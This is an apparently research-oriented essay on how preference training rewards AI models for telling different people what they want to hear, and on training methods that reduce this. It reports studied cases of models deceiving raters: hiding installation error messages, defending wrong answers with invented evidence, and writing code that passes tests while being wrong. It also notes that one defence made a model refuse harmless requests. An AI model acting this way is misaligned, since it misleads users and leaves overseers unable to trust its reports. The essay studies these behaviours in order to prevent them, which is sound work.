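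Tarsney's definition has a gap when a model claims to have an opinion. If the model tells Ana that it supports nuclear power and tells Ben that it opposes it, at least one of them has a false belief about the model, and both do if it has no opinions. But Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions include only publicly available information, which excludes Ben's private conversation, so Ana could study everything available and still believe that the model shares her view. The definition would work better here if those conditions also included the model's answers to other people.

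The philosophical dispute about omissions matters less when the model omits a risk, because the omission usually creates a false belief as well as a gap in knowledge. A person who asks whether a plan is safe and hears only its benefits will usually conclude that it is safe. If she then goes ahead with a plan that she would have rejected on reflection, the answer is also manipulative by Tarsney's standard. Williams and colleagues trained their model to give advice of this kind, which left out the risks of gambling.

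The first step of the argument fails for the vague answer because everyone gets the same words. The model can still deceive both sides if each mistakes the answer for agreement with its own view, so preventing a model from tailoring its answers is not enough to prevent deception.

### One speaker and two audiences

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that take no money or effort to make and that listeners cannot verify. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) study a speaker who knows which of two states the world is in and two listeners who do not. Each listener wants to choose the action that suits the true state. The speaker's gain from telling the truth may depend on the listener and the state.

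To apply this to Ana and Ben, suppose the speaker knows whether the evidence favours building nuclear plants. The table gives invented payoffs for telling the truth, compared with a payoff of 0 for convincing the listener of the opposite.

| Truth | Payoff from Ana | Payoff from Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence favours building | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| The evidence is against building | −2 | +3 | +1 |

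In private, a speaker does best by telling Ana that the evidence favours building and telling Ben that it favours not building, whatever the truth is, so neither claim is credible. But if both listeners hear the same statement, the speaker does better by telling the truth, whichever way the evidence points, because the temptations to lie to Ana and to Ben are opposed and partly cancel out. Farrell and Gibbons call this "mutual discipline", and suggest that it could make a politician more believable in front of liberals and conservatives together than with either group alone.

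A model that gives everyone the same answer is like the speaker in public, and a model that tailors its answers is like the speaker in private. The listeners in Farrell and Gibbons's game aren't deceived, because they understand the speaker's incentives. They ignore private claims that aren't credible and act on what they already believed. But a tailored answer can deceive Ana if she thinks the model would give everyone the same answer.

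Public answers can also be dishonest. If Ana's group makes up 80% of the audience and the payoffs count in proportion, telling everyone that the evidence is against building gives the speaker a payoff of 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 3, or −1, so the speaker would do better to tell everyone that the evidence favours building. With these payoffs, honesty is the speaker's better choice in both states only if Ana's group makes up between 40% and 60% of the audience. Requiring a model to give everyone the same answer prevents it from telling each side what that side wants to hear, but training can still reward the model for misleading everyone to please the majority.

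A second audience can also make a speaker less honest. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that the writer of a recommendation letter may be less candid if its subject will read it. In their model, a speaker with reason to be honest with each listener in private also has reason to be honest with both in public. But McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that this doesn't always hold with three types of speaker instead of two. In some cases, listeners can learn something in private even though no public statement would be credible.

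In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play such games in a laboratory and found that adding a second audience changed what the speaker communicated. Speakers also passed on more information in games where the theory allows honest communication than in games where it doesn't.

Sometimes a speaker does best by revealing nothing. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will be promoted. If the boss tells them, the one who lost out will leave, but if the boss remains "inscrutable", both may stay because each thinks she has a reasonable chance.

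A vague answer about nuclear power offers a similar advantage, but it can be more deceptive than the boss's silence. The employees know they haven't learned anything, and each is right to think she might be promoted, whereas Ana and Ben each think the model has agreed with them.

### Deception when raters agree

A model can learn to deceive raters even if they all have the same values and never contradict themselves. Lang and colleagues assume a single evaluator who has fixed values and cannot see everything the system does.

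In the main example, an AI assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. If an installation fails, the assistant can either let the error message appear or use a command that hides it. The user gives the log with the error a total of −4 and the log without it +1. Training on her judgments therefore rewards hiding the error, even though the installation failed in both cases. If the user were suspicious enough to treat the missing message as a bad sign, training would no longer reward hiding errors.

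Lang and colleagues prove a general result with a fairly simple argument. For any policy, on average:

apparent reward = true reward + overestimation error − underestimation error

If neither the policy that looks best to the rater nor the one that is truly best for her is best in both apparent and true reward, the first has a higher apparent reward but a lower true reward than the second. The rater must therefore overestimate the first policy's reward more than the second's, underestimate it less, or both.

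If the rater overestimates the true reward more, the AI shows deceptive inflation. If she underestimates it less, the AI shows what Lang and colleagues call "overjustification", giving up some true reward to make a better impression. For example, a PhD student might spend an entire weekly meeting giving her adviser accurate evidence of how hard she has worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

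The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, choices that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and a rater who always sees the same thing when the same events occur. It also leaves out systems that directly tell people about their own actions, so it doesn't fully describe a chatbot. But a rater reading an accident figure has a similar problem to the user reading the log, because she sees the claim without the evidence behind it.

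Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on people. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge whether the results were correct. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each, and the ten students who judged programs had ten minutes. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

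For the questions, one reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar answers, and the other on votes in Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The researchers chose this rule because their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

Training made people more likely to approve the models' work but barely improved its accuracy. The table also shows how often people accepted wrong results, counting only cases the model got wrong both before and after training.

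| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong results accepted before training | Wrong results accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The question-answering models had learned to defend wrong answers by choosing evidence selectively, inventing it, or making consistent arguments with subtle errors. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. Some of its programs were wrong but passed every test the evaluators wrote.

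The experiment didn't require raters to disagree. A misleading argument that convinces almost everyone earns more reward than one that convinces only Ana. Training could therefore reward deception even when raters always agree, if they all overlook the same errors.

By Tarsney's standard, an argument that persuades people of a wrong answer is deceptive if they would reject that answer with more time and information. It is much less clear whether the models intended to deceive. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on their own models. The models may have had no internal sign of deliberate deception, or the method may not have transferred to a different kind of model.

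The results may not apply directly to current chatbots. The models had about 7 billion parameters, the evaluators worked under time pressure, and the programming reward ignored most of the tests that a correct program had to pass. But many raters also work quickly, and users often ask a chatbot questions because they can't easily check the answers.

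## Training choices that reduce deceptive tailoring

Developers can reduce the reward for deceptive tailoring when they collect labels, turn them into scores, choose judges, or train the policy. Each change has a drawback, often because a model can use the same information about someone to help them or to flatter them.

### Treating a contradiction according to its cause

Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule for handling contradictory labels. The developer collects ordinary labels for a comparison, some repeat labels, and some labels from raters who may choose "no preference". If the share of raters who choose "no preference" is above a threshold, the developer asks for more information or has the model abstain. Otherwise, the developer personalizes the answer if persistent disagreement is high and averages the labels if it is low.

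In the synthetic test, the researchers set both thresholds at 0.15 and gave each comparison 512 ordinary labels and up to 64 of each of the other kinds. A developer is unlikely to have that many labels for one comparison, so they would probably have to apply the rule to groups of similar questions, such as all those about energy policy.

Dana's choice depends on whether the question mentions emissions or waste. Averaging her labels solves this problem only if the developer averages over both wordings. If the developer pools the labels and applies the result to both wordings, A wins half the time under each, and a policy earns no extra reward by matching its answer to the wording. If the labels stay attached to their own wordings, the reward model can learn the link between wording and preferred answer, however many labels there are.

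Following the rule would mean personalizing answers for Ana and Ben, but giving each of them the one-sided answer they like may be deceptive. Persistent disagreement can also come from mistakes that raters make consistently, so the developer still has to find out why raters differ and decide which parts of the answer should change.

### Weighting raters by reliability

Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, a method presented at the ICML 2026 conference, estimates how far to trust each rater. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) assume that every comparison has a hidden true result, either a win for one of the two answers or a tie. The method estimates how often each rater gives each label when a given result is true, then uses those estimates to update how probable each result is. It repeats both steps until the estimates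 settle.

The method then drops the comparisons it classes as ties and weights the rest by how much the reliable raters agree, from 0.5 for an even split to 0.88 for a unanimous vote.

When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with direct preference optimization on MultiPref, the method raised its win rate against GPT-4 on a benchmark of difficult requests from 43.7% to 46.6%. Most of the gain came from re-estimating the results, since removing the weights lowered the win rate only to 45.4%, while removing the reliability estimates lowered it to 42.5%. Results for other models and training methods ranged from large gains to small losses. The method also classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties and dropped them, up from 12% under simple voting.

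The method can override a consistent minority because it measures each rater's reliability by agreement with answers inferred from the same raters' labels. Suppose eight raters like Ana and two like Ben label a dataset that is entirely about nuclear power. If the estimates start from the majority's choices, Ben will appear wrong every time. An 8–2 split would get a weight of 0.64 if all raters counted equally, but it would count as nearly unanimous if the two dissenters had almost no influence. If Ben then labelled a new comparison alone and chose B, the method would infer that A was better, because he had always appeared to pick the worse answer.

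This is an extreme case. In a dataset where Ben usually agrees with the others, he would keep a good score and they would outvote him only on nuclear power. Huang and colleagues say they don't mean the hidden result to be the single correct answer, but their method still trains the model towards one winner per comparison. This may remove the reward for telling Ben what he wants to hear, but everyone would then get the majority's favourite.

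Developers could instead measure reliability by having each rater label the same items again. Ben would get a perfect score, but so would a rater who always picks the flattering answer.

### Representing disagreement in the reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the model outputs a mean and a variance, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is:

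P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the means and variances to make the raters' actual choices more probable. Another version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so the distribution doesn't have to be bell-shaped.

An even split between A and B doesn't show how much opinions vary, because two answers with equal means split evenly whatever their variances are. The model has to learn the variances from comparisons with other answers. Suppose A and the balanced answer C both have a mean of 2, while a poor answer has a mean of 0. If the standard deviation is 2 for A and 0.5 for the other two, C beats the poor answer 99.8% of the time, but A beats it only 83% of the time. The model can infer A's wider spread from these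 extra losses.

A developer can then train the policy on a cautious score, such as the level that an answer has a 99% chance of exceeding. That level is about 0.8 for C and −2.7 for A, so the policy gets a higher reward for C, the balanced answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this in 2023 on Anthropic's data, in which raters judged half of the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They trained reward models on the comparisons without indicating which criterion applied, then tested them on answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

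| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Chose the more helpful answer to an ordinary request |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several possible scores, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Several possible scores, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious score, since both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when the researchers used those models' average scores instead. The reward models only scored existing answers, so the experiment doesn't show how a chatbot trained on these scores would behave. The hidden conflict was also between two criteria rather than between people.

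Cautious scores have two drawbacks for tailoring. The vague answer that Ana and Ben both read as agreement would do well because its scores fall in a narrow range. A small group with a false belief could also lower the score of an accurate answer, because the method doesn't distinguish errors or random noise from differences in values.

### Keeping one person's preferences together

Distributional preference learning also doesn't record which scores came from the same person. Suppose a conversation has two replies, and each scores either +1 with Ana and −1 with Ben, or the reverse. Every reply then has the same distribution of scores, half +1 and half −1, so the method can't tell whether both replies suited Ana, for totals of +2 for her and −2 for Ben, or one reply suited each of them, for a total of 0 each.

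Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, address this by learning a set of reward functions, each of which scores every answer. They look for functions that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other function matches all the same labels and at least one more.

The method starts with random candidate reward functions and puts the labels in random order. It keeps the candidates that match the first label, then narrows these down with each later label, skipping any label that no remaining candidate matches. It repeats this process with new random orders, makes small random changes to the selected candidates, and starts again. When one of Ana's labels comes first, candidates that favour nuclear power remain and Ben's opposing labels have no effect; the reverse happens when one of Ben's comes first. The final set can therefore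 include a reward function for each of them, even though the method never receives their names.

The best policy for each group is provably Pareto-optimal if the labels contain no noise. But a Pareto-optimal policy need not be the best for any group, so the set may include a reward function that nobody holds, such as one that combines Ana's view on one question with Ben's on another. Noise is a serious problem for this approach because if one of Dana's random labels comes first, it could eliminate every candidate that disagrees with it.

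Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that keeping track of the person matters less for a single chatbot answer, since the risk there depends only on that answer's own distribution of scores. It matters more over a series of decisions. A developer could use the set of functions to check that no group does badly. A developer could also pick the function that fits a new user, but this would make tailoring easier.

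### Having someone else judge the answer

If a randomly chosen rater judges the answer to Ana's question, information about Ana no longer helps the policy predict the label. With the approval rates from the earlier example and an evenly split pool of raters, the policy would get more reward on average by giving Ana the balanced answer than by giving her A. But if 80% of the raters are like Ana, the policy would learn to give everyone A.

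Separating the two people works better than trying to delete clues about the asker. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that such clues can be spread throughout a text, with no particular words to remove. Researchers also cannot yet reliably remove the clues from a model's internal activations.

Earlier studies suggest that outside judges reward flattery less than askers do. Annotators who had not asked the question chose effusive agreement only about half the time, while Chatbot Arena voters, who judge answers to their own questions, clearly preferred agreement, even with invalid moral claims. This evidence is indirect because the studies used different answers and instructions. Outside judges might also reward agreement with whatever view the asker expresses, which would restore the incentive to tailor answers.

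The drawback of using outside raters is that they don't know what the asker needs. An engineer may not know whether an explanation of nuclear reactors made sense to the beginner who asked for it. Someone whose presentation has just failed may want comfort or a list of errors, and a stranger has to guess which. Developers could ask the user whether the answer was clear and useful, and ask someone else whether it was accurate and complete. The user might still rate a flattering answer as useful, so a high rating from the user should not make up for a poor rating on accuracy.

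### Personalizing openly

Another option is to give the reward model the rater's identity and control what the model can learn from it. Barreto and colleagues' system gives each rater personal weights on a shared set of answer features. When simulated raters had strongly opposed preferences, the system predicted new users' choices much better than an ordinary reward model, which did no better than chance.

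After 30 comparisons from one simulated user, the system picked a better answer than the ordinary reward model 66% of the time, excluding ties. The test used simple features, such as answer length and the number of adjectives and alliterations, so real preferences may be harder to learn.

A system like this can learn to prefer false answers as easily as short ones. In one test, answers had scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness, and each group of simulated raters valued one of these qualities and disliked another. Some raters therefore favoured less truthful answers, and the training treated this like any other preference. Barreto and colleagues used these negative weights only for illustration, and suggest limiting the features or the weights in real systems. For example, a developer could give every user the same positive weight on accuracy and let only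 the weights on length and tone vary.

Barreto and colleagues also argue that the language model provides a safeguard, because the reward model only selects among answers the language model generates. If all of those answers are accurate, personalization mainly affects subjective qualities such as style. This doesn't protect Ana, because answers A and B are both accurate and the reward model could still always select A for her. Barreto and colleagues also warn that personalization could encourage sycophancy and echo chambers.

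Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, personalizes something much narrower, which is how each rater uses a rating scale. One person may give a decent answer 80 out of 100 while another gives it 50. Raj leaves the shared reward model unchanged and converts its score for each person:

predicted rating = personal slope × reward model's score + personal offset

The offset captures how generous a rater is overall, and the slope captures how far apart they place good and bad answers. Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so the method moves each one towards the average of all raters:

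weight on the personal estimate = variation between raters / (variation between raters + uncertainty of the estimate)

Suppose a rater's own scores suggest that she is 20 points more generous than average. If the variation between raters is 100 and the uncertainty is 300, that estimate gets a weight of 0.25, and the method adds 5 points. If more ratings reduce the uncertainty to 25, the weight rises to 0.8 and the method adds 16 points.

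On PRISM, the method reduced the typical error in predicting 1,394 people's ratings from 25.52 to 23.33 points (8.58%). Correcting only the offsets reduced it by 7.46%, so most of the benefit came from learning who rated generously and who rated harshly. The method needs about five ratings per person to be worthwhile. With about three, it predicted ratings less accurately than making no personal correction.

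As long as the slopes are positive, converting the scores never changes their order, so if the shared reward model scores answer A above answer B, A stays above B for both Ana and Ben. The method correctly predicted 68.34% of choices between two answers both with and without the personal corrections. On its own, the correction therefore doesn't reward a policy for telling Ana and Ben different things, but it also can't represent their disagreement about nuclear power.

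Predictions improved for 71.9% of people and got worse for the rest. The method moves its predictions furthest towards the average for people with few ratings, and Raj warns that these people may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups.

### Which parts of an answer should vary

Earlier examples suggest a rough division between the parts of an answer that can depend on the user and the parts that should stay the same.

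| Part of the answer | Should it depend on who asks? |
|---|---|
| Language, length and difficulty | Yes |
| Examples and background explanations | Yes, according to what the person already knows |
| Advice on a personal decision | Yes, if the person's needs or circumstances justify the difference |
| Emphasis | Only if the important points on the other side remain |
| Facts, figures and degree of confidence | No |
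| Overall assessment of the same evidence | No |
| Opinions the model claims to hold | No |

The model can word a warning about a serious risk differently for different people, but it shouldn't leave the warning out because someone dislikes bad news. It could also tell Ana that it chose examples about emissions because she is interested in the climate, and offer the case about waste. This would correct her assumption that everyone gets the same answer.

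In its February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to let the way a user phrases an objective question change the facts in their answer, and not to change their stance just to agree with the user. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic allowed Claude to choose what to emphasize and to frame things with compassion, but not to mislead people. It also generally discouraged deliberate vagueness.

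OpenAI's rule is easier to test, because a researcher can vary a question's phrasing and compare the facts in the answers. But it doesn't specify how much emphasis may vary on a topic like nuclear power, where a one-sided answer for or against can be accurate. Anthropic's rule directly covers emphasis and vagueness but requires judging what is misleading. Neither rule is evidence of how the models behave, which depends on what training rewards.

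### Training a model to answer different people alike

Consistency training rewards a model for giving the same answer when an irrelevant detail of the prompt changes. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to do this. Both pair a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, with a version in which the user says they favour a wrong answer.

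Two training methods reduced sycophancy about equally well across several models. One takes the model's answer to a prompt without the user's opinion and trains the model to give the same answer when the opinion is included. The other trains the model to have similar internal activations for both prompts just before it answers. Training on activations raised the rate at which Gemma 2 2B, a small model, resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 64%. Training on answers didn't reduce the models' accuracy on ordinary questions.

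The methods depend on the model answering the clean prompt well. If it answers badly, it learns to give the bad answer consistently. Irpan and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much. When they used the first method against jailbreaks, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of harmful answers on one test fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused many more harmless requests that looked dangerous. A model trained to ignore Ana's opinion might similarly start to ignore her circumstances.

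Imran and colleagues found that training on clean answers also made two models much less likely to acknowledge the user's opinion when it had still changed their answer. A clean answer never mentions the user's opinion, so copying it trains the model not to mention it either. This made the remaining sycophancy harder to detect, much as filtering led the booking model trained by Williams and colleagues to mislead users less obviously.

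Their alternative, rate matching, compares how often the model does something rather than what it writes. Suppose it chooses the user's wrong answer 40% of the time when the user suggests it and 5% of the time otherwise. The reward for each response to the prompt with the suggestion is:

reward = −(rate with the suggestion − rate without it) × (1 if the response follows the suggestion, 0 if not, minus the rate with the suggestion)

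A response that follows the suggestion earns −0.35 × 0.6, or −0.21, and one that doesn't follow it earns −0.35 × −0.4, or +0.14. As the two rates converge, both rewards shrink towards zero. The model can still mention the user's opinion without a direct penalty.

The researchers trained on one kind of misleading cue and tested on five others. For Llama 3.1 8B, rate matching and copying clean answers reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. For OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B, only rate matching reduced it on average. Rate matching didn't make either model significantly less likely to acknowledge the new cues, though GPT OSS acknowledged the cue it was trained on less often. The method needed only 64 questions, but the models had to write 128 responses to each of two versions of every question, or 16,384 responses in total.

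Rate matching can also work without a clean prompt, by moving the rates for several versions of a prompt towards their average, though Imran and colleagues did not test this. A developer could write one version of the nuclear question from a climate campaigner and another from someone worried about waste, then train the model to recommend building equally often in response to both. This training directly penalizes the model for giving Ana and Ben opposite conclusions.

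Equal rates don't guarantee honesty. The model could recommend building to everyone, give everyone the vague answer, or make the same recommendation while slanting the evidence differently for each person. To discourage this, a developer could also measure whether the answers omit the same risks and whether the recommendation changes when the evidence does. If a report in the prompt doubles the estimated cost of the plants, the model should tell both Ana and Ben.
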